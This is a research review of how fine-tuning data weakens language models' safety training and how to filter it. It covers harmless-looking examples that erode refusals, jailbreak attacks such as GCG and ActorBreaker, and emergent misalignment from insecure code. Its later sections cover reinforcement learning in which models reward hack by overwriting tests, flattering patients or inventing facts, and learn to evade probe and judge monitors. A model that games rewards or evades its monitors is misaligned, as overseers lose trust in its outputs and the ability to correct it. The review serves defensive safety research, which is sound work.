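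### The harmless examples that do the damage

He et al. searched for the most damaging part of Alpaca, a widely used set of about 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. They first removed refusals and entries with openly harmful content.

They then took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and with a refusal. For every answer they computed the gradient over its first ten tokens, where a refusal usually shows itself. Averaging the gradients of the harmful answers gave $g_{\text{harm}}$, and averaging those of the refusals gave $g_{\text{safe}}$. The two-sided gradient score of a candidate example $z$ is

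$$\text{score}(z) = \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

where $g(z)$ is the example's own gradient, scaled to a standard length because the unscaled version favoured short answers. A high score means that a small training step on $z$ would do more to encourage the harmful answers than to encourage the refusals.

To test the score, He et al. fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on 100 examples at a time. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of 520 harmful test requests.

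| The 100 training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| openly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| highest two-sided gradient scores | 66.5% |
| lowest two-sided gradient scores | 3.8% |
| highest scores without the refusal half | 46.6% |
| lowest scores without the refusal half | 53.1% |
| random lists | 39.4% |
| random mathematics | 56.3% |
| random examples with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

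A hundred harmless examples did as much damage as a hundred harmful ones. (The paper's headline figure of over 70% comes from a simpler score, the similarity of an example's activations to those of harmful answers. It reached 71.0% on Alpaca but only 31.8% on Dolly, another general instruction set, where the gradient score reached 53.3%.)

The refusal half of the score was essential. Without it, the examples ranked safest did slightly more damage than those ranked most harmful. On Dolly, the one-sided ranking was backwards. Attack success was 4.9% for the highest-scoring examples, which should have been the most harmful, and 47.9% for the lowest-scoring.

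Of the top 100 examples selected from Alpaca, 45 asked for a list. When He and colleagues replaced the illegal-activity references with hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. The rewriting test is the best evidence that the format itself matters, because the attack success rate quadrupled although the content stayed the same. He and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. Training on answers that start with "1." may make the model less likely to start with "I'm sorry".

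Models are often fine-tuned on mathematics, so this is a practical problem. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, gave an attack success rate of 41.0%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 lowest-scoring problems. Accuracy on other word problems was 18.4% without fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on the random problems and 19.2% after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Using the lowest-scoring problems therefore halved the attack success rate but lost about two thirds of the gain in accuracy, although differences in accuracy this small could be chance. The simpler activation score failed here, because its highest-scoring problems led to a lower attack success rate (18.3%) than its lowest-scoring ones (47.3%).

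### LARF, a cheaper score from one layer

Gradients take a lot of computing, while activations take little but are less reliable. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, tried to make activations more reliable by choosing which layer of the network to read. Their method, LARF, has four steps.

1. Find the layer most closely tied to refusal. Li and colleagues collected 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about how to "kill time", which a nervous model may refuse. They strengthened and weakened each layer's parameters by 10% and 20%, and counted the refusals each time. They chose the layer with the largest value of

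$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where $c_l^{+}$ and $c_l^{-}$ are the numbers of refusals with layer $l$ strengthened and weakened by a fraction $\alpha$. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 this was layer 13, and in Qwen 2.5, a model from Alibaba, it was layer 18.

2. Run 100 harmful requests through the model, each paired once with an unsafe answer and once with a refusal. Record the chosen layer's activations at the end of each answer, and average them to get $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$.

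3. Record the activations $r$ of each candidate example in the same way, and compute

$$\text{score} = \cos(r,\, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r,\, r_{\text{safe}})$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

4. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

To illustrate the subtraction, suppose activations have only three numbers, rather than the thousands that real ones have. The first measures talk of crime and danger, the second eager compliance, and the third everyday subjects. Suppose the averages are $r_{\text{unsafe}} = (4, 3, 0)$ and $r_{\text{safe}} = (4, -3, 0)$. Both involve dangerous subjects because the requests were the same, and they differ only in compliance.

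In one candidate, a user asks for ten slogans for a bakery and the model gives a long, cheerful list. Its activations are $(2, 3, 6)$. In another, a user asks how long burglars go to prison and the model gives a short, cautious answer. Its activations are $(8, -1, 4)$.

| Candidate | Similarity to unsafe | Similarity to safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bakery slogans | 17/35 = 0.49 | −1/35 = −0.03 | 0.51 |
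| prison terms | 29/45 = 0.64 | 35/45 = 0.78 | −0.13 |

The question about burglars looks worse than the slogans when the score measures only closeness to unsafe answers, but the slogans look worse when the score also subtracts closeness to safe answers. Li and colleagues compared these one-sided and two-sided scores on real data, and the two-sided score did better at both ends of the ranking.

LARF took half an hour on one graphics processor to score Alpaca. The two-sided gradient score took three hours on four.

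### Finding bad data is easier than cleaning a dataset

Li and colleagues report two kinds of result, only one of which is about filtering. When they trained Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest LARF scores, its attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, rose from 3.5% to 39%. Training on 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5%, so about 15 points of the increase came from fine-tuning on Alpaca itself and about 20 came from choosing the highest-scoring examples. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered the rate to 0%.

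The filtering test used 10,000 examples each from datasets for coding, medical questions and mathematics. It compared removing the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from each dataset with removing 2,000 at random, and measured attack success on a different collection of harmful requests, DirectHarm4. Compared with random removal, filtering by score reduced attack success from 28% to 22% for Llama 3 with the coding data, but left it at 14.5% for Llama 3.1 with the mathematics data. The average reduction across all nine combinations of model and dataset was only 2.7 percentage points. Performance on the intended tasks stayed within about 1% of the random baseline.

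Training only on the highest-scoring examples means training on the worst 2% of Alpaca. Removing the worst fifth of a dataset leaves most of the damage if each remaining example weakens refusals slightly. The specialised datasets were also more uniform. Of the Alpaca examples that LARF flagged for Llama 3.1, 87.2% had point-by-point answers, compared with 27.6% overall. In the mathematics data the figures were 2.1% and 0.7%, so there were far fewer such examples to find.

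Results for larger models were mixed. On the medical data, LARF lowered attack success from 26.3% to 20.3% for Qwen 2.5 72B, but only from 56.5% to 55.8% for Llama 3 70B. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and suggest combining it with changes to the training method.

### Scoring examples by how compliant they are

A model could start answering harmful requests because it no longer recognises them as harmful, or because it has become more willing to answer anything. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of each in Llama 3's activations. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but those for harmful requests were now closer to the activations associated with compliance. They conclude that the model still recognises harm and has become more compliant.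 The evidence is suggestive, but a distinction can be readable from the activations without the model using it.

Their score follows from this explanation. They take 100 harmful requests and subtract the average activations of refusals from those of harmful answers, which gives a compliance direction $v$. They read it from the layer where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart along that direction. An example $x$ then scores

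$$\text{score}(x) = (h(y') - h(y)) \cdot v$$

where $h$ gives the average activations of an answer, $y'$ is the answer in the dataset and $y$ is what the model would have said itself. The score measures how much more compliant the dataset's answer is than the model's own. An eager answer gets a low score if the model was already that eager, because it has little to teach. To avoid generating every $y$, Zhang and colleagues use the activations at the end of the request as a substitute.

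In the comparison, each method removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives attack success on DirectHarm4. SEAL learns its ranking.

| Filter | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| model before fine-tuning | 11.0% | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| none | 61.8% | 23.8% | 61.8% |
| two-sided gradient score | 52.0% | 17.8% | 60.3% |
| SEAL | 42.5% | 16.3% | 43.8% |
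| LARF | 39.5% | 15.0% | 34.8% |
| compliance score | 32.5% | 14.3% | 26.8% |

These improvements are much larger than those Li and colleagues found on specialised data, perhaps because Alpaca contains so many of the lists that the scores pick out. But the best filter still left Llama 3.1 about three times as likely to comply as before fine-tuning. The comparison also has no random-removal baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on Dolly, where one rival method has identical results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on all three benchmarks. That looks like a copying error, so those results need some caution.

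Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for unsafe content, was better at finding damaging data than its reputation suggests. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that it rated most unsafe gave an attack success rate of 82.5%, not far below the 91.0% for examples selected by the compliance score. But training on the 1,000 examples that it rated safest gave 66.8%, well above the 37.0% for random examples. A classifier of this kind can therefore find some damaging data, but the examples it rates safe may still be damaging.

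A separate method, also called *DataShield* (2026), builds its safe and unsafe references from several models instead of one. It removes the riskiest examples and masks risky passages in the rest, so that the model doesn't learn from those passages. If a long, useful answer has one bad paragraph, masking could keep the rest of it for training.

### Learning which examples conflict with a trusted set

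All the scores so far depend on someone choosing what to compare, such as gradients or activations. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead learn a weight for each example. They look for the weights $w$ that make the fine-tuned model fit a trusted set as well as possible:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell(\theta^*(w);\, z_i^{\text{safe}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, \ell(\theta;\, z_j)$$

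The right-hand part trains a model on the weighted pool of $N$ examples. The left-hand part measures how badly that model predicts the $M$ trusted answers. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every change of weights, so SEAL adjusts the model and the weights together.

The full version of SEAL trains two copies of the model, one on the pool and the trusted set, the other on the pool alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example probably conflicts with the trusted data, and SEAL lowers its weight. The main experiments used a version without the second copy, which needs less compute. After training, SEAL keeps only the examples with the highest weights.

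Shen and colleagues tested the filter on a pool of 90,000 ordinary instruction examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, keeping 80% of the pool. On harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the filtered Llama 3 model's answers to those of a model trained on the whole pool 69.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a model trained on a random 80%. Adding a few safety examples to the unfiltered data gave a rate of 64.5%, and combining this with the filter gave 77.3%.

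This test suited the filter because the unsafe examples made up almost exactly the 20% that it removed. The trusted set also came from the same source as the ordinary examples, so SEAL could do well by learning to recognise that source. Shen and colleagues also tested SEAL with Llama 2 on a pool of harmless data, removing 10% of it. On harmful requests, SEAL's model won 52.6% of comparisons and the random filter's model won 53.5%. SEAL did slightly better than the random filter on average across three kinds of test, but these results give little reason to expect SEAL to help much with the harmless-looking examples that He and colleagues found.

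Li and colleagues also report that SEAL is poor at finding damaging data. However, they report identical attack success rates for the 1,000 examples SEAL ranked worst and the 1,000 it ranked best in all 18 comparisons. Two different training sets would almost never produce such identical results, so the comparison isn't reliable evidence against SEAL.

### SafeTulu, a filter for nearly a million examples

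The experiments above mostly used pools of 10,000 to 112,000 examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) filtered Tulu 3, an open collection of 939,343 examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. They call the filtered version SafeTulu.

To make gradients affordable at this size, they developed a method called SimpleLoRIF. It computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, which avoids most of the expensive backward pass. The gradient of each layer is a large table of numbers. SimpleLoRIF shrinks it to 32 rows and 32 columns with fixed random projections, then approximates the small table as the product of two lists, $u$ and $v$, of 32 numbers each. This stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples $x$ and $y$ is

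$$s(x, y) = \sum_{\ell} \left(u_\ell(x) \cdot u_\ell(y)\right)\left(v_\ell(x) \cdot v_\ell(y)\right)$$

summed over the layers $\ell$. With a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, computing the compressed gradients for all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

The filter's only reference set is 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset. SimpleLoRIF groups these answers into clusters and scores each training example against its closest cluster, so an example can score highly by matching just one kind of unsafe answer. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and fine-tuned four models on the rest.

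They compared SafeTulu with training on everything, removing a random 20%, and removing the 20% that an AI judge rated least safe based on its content. They also tried the two-sided gradient score. They attacked each model with GCG, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to comply. They also used ActorBreaker, which spreads the request over an innocent-looking conversation. The table shows average attack success over three training runs.

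| Model and attack | All data | Random 20% removed | AI judge | Two-sided gradient score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B, GCG | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GCG | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B, GCG | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GCG | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, ActorBreaker | 43.0% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
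| Llama 3.2 1B, ActorBreaker | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B, ActorBreaker | 47.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ActorBreaker | 41.7% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 37.7% |

SafeTulu has the lowest rate in every row, even compared with random removal, which makes this the most convincing filtering result for text so far. The gains are moderate, though. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%", which is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen. The three small models improved by 7 to 11 percentage points against GCG and by 3 to 7 against ActorBreaker. The 8B model has a larger relative fall against GCG, 40%, but removing examples at random produced nearly half of that fall.

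The filtered models did about as well as the others on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. They also refused harmless requests about as often, so the safety gain didn't come from refusing everything. The gain depended on how much data the filter removed, and for Llama 3.2 1B it disappeared when the filter removed 40%.

Reddy and colleagues found that the filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, including plain refusals of harmful requests. This may have happened because the filter used only an unsafe reference set, and a refusal and an unsafe answer can follow very similar requests. If so, protecting the refusals might improve the filter further, but the experiments didn't test this.

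The other removed examples don't match the profile from earlier studies. LARF and the compliance score both flag long answers, but in six of the eleven main subsets of Tulu 3, the examples that SafeTulu removed were clearly shorter than those it kept. The removed examples included more arithmetic word problems, simple programming tasks and failed runs of Python code, while worked algebra tended to be kept. One possible explanation is that short, direct answers teach a model to comply at once. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive, because they haven't removed each type separately and retrained. Developers would be unwise to delete all their lists, long answers or word problems based on any one of these studies.

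Reddy and colleagues also used only one unsafe reference set, and they tested for general compliance with harmful requests but not for narrower faults such as flattery.

### Tracing harm back to insecure code

A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is one of several ways that clean-looking text can carry a hidden trait. Reddy and colleagues used it to test whether gradients connect training data to harmful behaviour that looks completely different from that data.

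One experiment used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. It scored each example by its average gradient similarity to harmful answers that two models, already trained on the insecure code, had given to non-coding questions. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores above a random secure one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

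The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. The Mistral result is striking because insecure code and, for example, a hateful remark have almost nothing in common on the surface. But a filter has to work before the model is trained on the bad data, and the original models, which had not been trained on insecure code, gave AUCs of only 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so the method looks more useful for finding the cause of a problem than for preventing it.

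The choice of model also mattered. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC dropped to 0.247. Secure code outscored insecure code about three times in four, so a filter would have removed mostly the wrong examples. With SafeTulu, by contrast, gradients from one small Qwen model helped all four models. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general malice is less direct, so it depends more on the model.

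### When resemblance to safety data is a bad sign

In the two-sided scores, resemblance to refusals counts as a good sign. But Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that resemblance to a model's safety-training data can be a bad sign. They suspected that if this data is too similar to the later fine-tuning task, the model learns to refuse only within a narrow range and easily stops refusing.

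To control the safety training, the researchers built their own assistants from base models. The safety data consisted of 7,774 harmful requests paired with refusals. For each later task, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task, the same number least similar, and a random subset for comparison. They trained one assistant on each subset, fine-tuned all of them on that task, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers.

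After safety training on 5,000 examples and then fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe answers 44.7% of the time when the safety examples were high-similarity, 41.3% when they were random and 39.7% when they were low-similarity. Hsiung and colleagues give the largest gap between high and low similarity as 10.33 percentage points, but some gaps in their full results are larger. For example, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gave unsafe answers after fine-tuning on chat summaries 88.3% of the time with high-similarity safety examples and 68.3% with low-similarity ones.

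The pattern is common, but with 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca, the random subset left Llama 2 7B with 56.3% unsafe answers, compared with 48.3% for the high-similarity subset. High-similarity data was also sometimes less effective before any further fine-tuning. Llama 2 13B gave unsafe answers 16.7% of the time after training on 5,000 high-similarity examples and 10.3% of the time after training on low-similarity ones. Part of the later gap may therefore reflect guardrails that were weaker to begin with rather than guardrails that wore away faster.

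These findings are compatible with the filtering results, because LARF changes the fine-tuning data and keeps the model's safety training fixed, whereas Hsiung and colleagues did the reverse.

Hsiung and colleagues also measured similarity differently from LARF. They used plain similarity at the final layer of a model with no safety training, which probably reflects format, length and subject more than willingness to refuse. LARF's score is a difference, read at a layer chosen for its link to refusal, so shared subject and format mostly cancel. A numbered list of reasons for declining a request and a numbered list of interview tips could look alike under plain similarity but get very different LARF scores.

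The findings could still conflict for a simpler filter that uses the original safety-training data as the trusted set and keeps the fine-tuning examples that most resemble it overall. If Hsiung and colleagues are right about narrowness, this filter could select the very data that weakens the guardrails. Testing this would require keeping the safety training fixed and varying how closely the fine-tuning data resembles it, which neither group did.

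In a smaller experiment, Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of lists. This weakened the model's refusals more than fine-tuning on the 100 examples closest to harmful answers did, even though they chose the cluster without using any harmful examples as references. They attribute this to how similar the examples were, but the list format could also explain much of it. Developers who filter by similarity should at least check whether the examples they keep are nearly all of one kind.

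## Filtering a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the pool of rollouts changes as the model changes, whereas robot recordings and instruction datasets are fixed before training starts. A filter that worked well on the first thousand rollouts may therefore work badly on the next thousand.

The pool also tends to shift towards whatever the filter misses. If the filter misses a bad rollout that earns high reward, the update makes similar rollouts more likely, and the filter will probably miss many of those too. A fixed dataset doesn't change in this way. When one harmful episode earns the most reward, reinforcement learning can produce the hypothetical worst case for likelihood thresholds, a pool that consists almost entirely of that episode.

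Most of the research concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. The direct tests of filtering use detectors trained or designed to recognise this known bad behaviour, not to measure distance from trusted behaviour, so these tests are closer to filtering with an unsafe reference set. A few other experiments start from trusted behaviour, but they use it to judge, reward or constrain the model's learning, and none simply drops the rollouts that look unfamiliar.

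### One update with screening

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use a common training method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. With screening, one update works like this:

1. The model produces a group of 16 rollouts for one problem.
2. A scoring program gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
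3. A detector flags the rollouts that look like reward hacking.
4. The training program sets the flagged rollouts aside and compares each remaining one with the average of the rest.
5. The update makes the better-than-average rollouts more probable and the others less probable.

The comparison in step 4 gives each rollout a number called its advantage. If $K$ is the set of unflagged rollouts, with average reward $\bar r_K$ and standard deviation $s_K$, then

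$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r_K}{s_K} \ \text{ for } i \in K, \qquad A_i = 0 \ \text{ for flagged rollouts}$$

A penalty uses the same detector but keeps the flagged rollouts in the group and subtracts from their rewards, so the update can make them less probable.

Suppose a problem has eight rollouts. Two solve it honestly, three hack the scoring program and three fail. Passing earns 3.5 points and failing earns 0.5. The table shows the advantages with a perfect detector.

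| Rollouts | No intervention | Screening | Penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| two honest solutions | +0.77 | +1.22 | +1.73 |
| three hacks | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| three failures | −1.29 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

Without intervention, the update encourages hacks as much as honest solutions. With screening, it no longer encourages hacks, and with the penalty, it discourages them as strongly as failures. If no rollout in the group solves the problem honestly, the group provides no training signal under either method. Screening leaves only failures, which all have the same reward, and the penalty lowers the hacks to that same reward, so every advantage is zero.

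### The Qwen3-4B benchmark

Wong and colleagues published a first comparison of the two methods in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems. The training environment had a loophole. The scoring program called a test function by name, and if the model's answer defined a function with that name, the model's version replaced the real tests. Before training, the model did or attempted this in 0.09% of answers. It usually found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers to test problems were reward hacks, meaning they passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway.

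With a perfect detector, which used the real tests to identify every hack, the final hacking rate was 0.9% under screening and about 0% under a penalty. Both methods also produced models that were slightly better at programming than those trained in an environment without the loophole. The researchers didn't expect this and couldn't fully explain it.

The gap between penalties and screening was wider with imperfect detectors. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Using the probe for a penalty prevented hacking in every run, but when it was used for screening, the model learned to hack in one run. Another detector was a judge, a second language model that reads the answers. When the judge was used for screening, the trained model learned to hack in two of three runs. Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs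 and one penalty run. Each setting had only three runs, but the results agree with those for the perfect detector.

The one benefit of screening was that screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones at the same detector accuracy. When a detector wrongly flags a good answer, screening only discards it, whereas a penalty trains the model to avoid what was in it. GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so the penalty isn't limited to the part that caused it.

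A penalty can also be too small. If a detector catches 90% of hacks and the penalty cancels the reward for passing, a hack earns 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 points otherwise, or 0.8 on average. An honest failure earns 0.5 points, so the model still scores higher by hacking on problems it can't solve. Raising the penalty to 4 points lowers the average for a hack to −0.1, but wrongly flagged answers also lose more points.

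### Why dropping bad rollouts leaves habits behind

Some hacking remained even after a perfect detector had removed every hack from the updates, probably because screening removes bad rollouts but not the habits that lead to them. In the benchmark, an answer that solved the problem and also replaced the tests didn't count as a hack, so it stayed in the group, earned full reward and became more probable. This strengthened the habit of replacing the tests, which produces a hack when the model can't solve the problem.

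A penalty doesn't directly target that habit either, but it lowers the probability of answers that replace the tests and fail. These answers share much of their text with the harmless ones, so the penalty probably makes the harmless ones less likely too. The researchers saw little or no such growth under penalties with a perfect detector.

A similarity filter could do better here if its trusted set contained only answers that leave the tests alone. It would then reject the habit of interfering with the tests as well as the hack itself, without anyone having to define the habit as hacking. But it would also discard some correct solutions, and the benchmark didn't include this version of the filter.

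Another drawback of heavy screening is that it shrinks the batch. Each update used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. In one run with the probe, screening eventually removed more than half of them. The few hacks that got through then had more influence on the update, which led to more hacks and therefore more screening.

For an extreme example, suppose 15 of the 16 rollouts for a problem are hacks, the other is an honest failure, and the detector catches 14 of the hacks. Screening leaves one hack with 3.5 points and one failure with 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The update encourages hacking even though the detector caught 93% of the hacks. With a 3-point penalty instead of screening, the missed hack has an advantage of +3.9, but the 14 caught ones have −0.26 each, so the advantages of all 15 hacks sum to only about +0.26.

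A serious risk with a strict similarity filter is that, if its trusted set is fixed, it may reject more and more rollouts as the model improves, because legitimate learning also moves a model away from its early behaviour. Developers should therefore monitor the share of rollouts that the filter rejects, and pause training to investigate if it rises sharply.

### The follow-up in three environments

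The 2026 study used ten runs per setting and trained the coding models for 400 steps instead of 200. It also added two environments:

- In a medical chat, the model answers patients who suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that matches a physician's earns 1 point, but agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns half a point, so the model learns to flatter.
- In a biography task, the reward gives too much weight to the number of facts, so the model learns to invent them.

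In the coding environment, simple penalties worked much worse than before. In most runs, the model still learned to hack, whether the detector was a probe or a judge. One likely reason is that the new probe was more realistic, since it was trained on unrelated examples of deception and flattery, while the December probe was trained on examples of the loophole itself.

Detectors can lose accuracy while a model trains against them, so testing them beforehand isn't enough. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time. The simulated detectors prevented hacking as well as or better than real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training.

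The study also now recommends screening over penalties when the detector is a probe, because screening puts less pressure on the model to escape detection. Screening had no benefit with judges, and in some runs that combined it with probes, the model still learned to hack. Stronger penalties generally prevented more hacking, but with the strongest design, which doubled the penalty and scaled it to the detector's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

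Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a detector, the model learned to hack in every run on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. When the model can earn reward by solving the problems, it gains less from exploiting the loophole.

For the other two environments, Wong and colleagues improved the method by flagging more rollouts, using easier problems, and either switching to a more capable judge or screening with the probe. The table shows reward hacking relative to training without a detector.

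| Environment | Detector | Simple penalty | Improved version | Change with improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | probe | no reduction | screening | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | judge | some reduction | penalty | −23.2 points |
| Biography | probe | no reduction | screening | −9 points |
| Biography | judge | no reduction | penalty | −86.2 points |

At the cut-off used for the improved version, the medical probe flagged 75% of the flattering answers in a validation set, but also 48% of the acceptable ones. Even so, the trained model's medical performance was only 1.2 points lower than without a detector. Discarding many rollouts apparently does little harm when the model can always produce more, at least when the problems are fairly easy. Developers with a fixed set of 100 robot demonstrations can't replace the ones they discard.

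The biography results are weaker than the table suggests. A biography counted as a hack only if it was very detailed and the reference text supported fewer than 20% of its claims. The model trained with the best judge avoided such hacks, but the reference text supported only 32% of its claims, compared with 49% for a model trained on a better-balanced reward.

The paper's ICML 2026 abstract reports that improved detectors cut hacking "from 70-100% to 0%", but the full text from November reports only that some interventions brought hacking down to its level before training, and that none fully prevented it without affecting performance.

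### When the detector knows only some kinds of hacking

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, gave their detectors deliberate blind spots to see what the model would learn. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers to reach a target and return its solution with a test file. The reward depended on that test file, so the model could cheat by changing the files in at least three ways, only one of which the detector recognised.

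Under a penalty, the model stopped cheating in the way that the detector recognised, but it cheated in another way, which the detector missed, in about 26% of its answers. Ward and colleagues also tried screening in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, and both methods left high rates of undetected cheating. The choice between screening and a penalty therefore matters less when the detector misses a lot of cheating.

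Their own method, GRAFT, trains on the flagged rollouts instead of dropping them. It adds two new sets of parameters to the model. Flagged rollouts change only one set, which the developers delete after training. In the number task, this reduced hacking of all kinds to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The detector never affects the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for evading it. But the method can fail if undetected hacks have too little in common with the detected ones.

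Filtering can also start before reinforcement learning does. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number task, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. The model first learned from recorded solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. When the recorded solutions included no hacks, hacking stayed near zero throughout the second stage and the model's true success rate reached about 78%. Penalties also preserved performance, helped by a detector that only had to check whether the model had altered a file. (Even a small share of hacks in the recorded solutions can matter, which is a question for setting the cut-off.)

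### Admitting only experience that fits trusted data

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closer to filtering with a trusted set. Its agents start with a set of experiences free of hacking, and a filter accepts or discards each new experience. The experiments use small simulated worlds and robots, and each experience is a single step, not a whole episode.

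The agent uses the trusted experiences to learn what reward to expect in each situation and how much future reward should follow. When a new step earns a reward close to the expected one, the agent keeps it. When the reward is surprising, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new step and the other without it. It then estimates how well each copy would do, using what it had learned before the surprise. If the estimates are $\hat J_{\text{with}}$ and $\hat J_{\text{without}}$, it keeps the step only if

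$$\hat J_{\text{with}} \ge \hat J_{\text{without}}$$

If each estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, accepting a step can make the first copy's true performance at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the second's. This guarantee covers a single decision, but a long run involves many decisions.

One test world has a box that the agent should push upwards and a button that gives five points. In one version, pressing the button repeatedly moves the box down. A copy trained on the button press pursues the button and neglects the box, so it gets a lower estimate and the agent discards the step. In another version, the agent can press the button and still push the box up, and the filter accepts the button presses even though they are just as surprising.

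A simpler filter that discarded every surprising step also prevented the agent from learning the best behaviour in the box world, because it threw away useful experience. This is probably the most direct warning for a similarity filter, which would also reject experiences for being unfamiliar. Discarding suspicious steps worked better than keeping them with a large penalty, the opposite of the result in the December benchmark. But this was for a reason specific to this method, in which the penalties also changed how the copies behaved and made the comparison less reliable.

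Across seven simulated tasks, agents trained with the filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The full filter may not always be necessary, because learning only from the rewards predicted by the original trusted data matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter made continuous-control training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, and it would accept a hack that the trusted data had already taught the agent to value.

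### Using resemblance to demonstrations as a reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. An answer's reward is the product of two numbers:

$$R(y) = V(y)\, f(y), \qquad f(y) = \frac{D(y)}{D(y) + \pi(y)}$$

$V(y)$ is 1 if the answer passes the automatic check and 0 otherwise. An ideal discriminator outputs $f(y)$, the same ratio as the classifier that separates trusted robot runs from a pool, but with $\pi(y)$ in place of the pool's distribution. Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model currently produces the answer. Because $\pi(y)$ changes as the model trains, the discriminator has to keep learning throughout training.

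The hacking test used the same number task with Qwen2.5-3B. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking rates above 96%, even with penalties for diverging from the starting model. Adding the discriminator cut the rate to 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the true reward. Hacking increased briefly around step 30 and then fell again, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it once it became common. (In the Qwen3-4B coding environment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that an ordinary divergence penalty stopped hacking but lost most of the gain in accuracy, whereas anchoring only the model's behaviour under its default prompt kept hacking at or below 0.2% and preserved the gain.)

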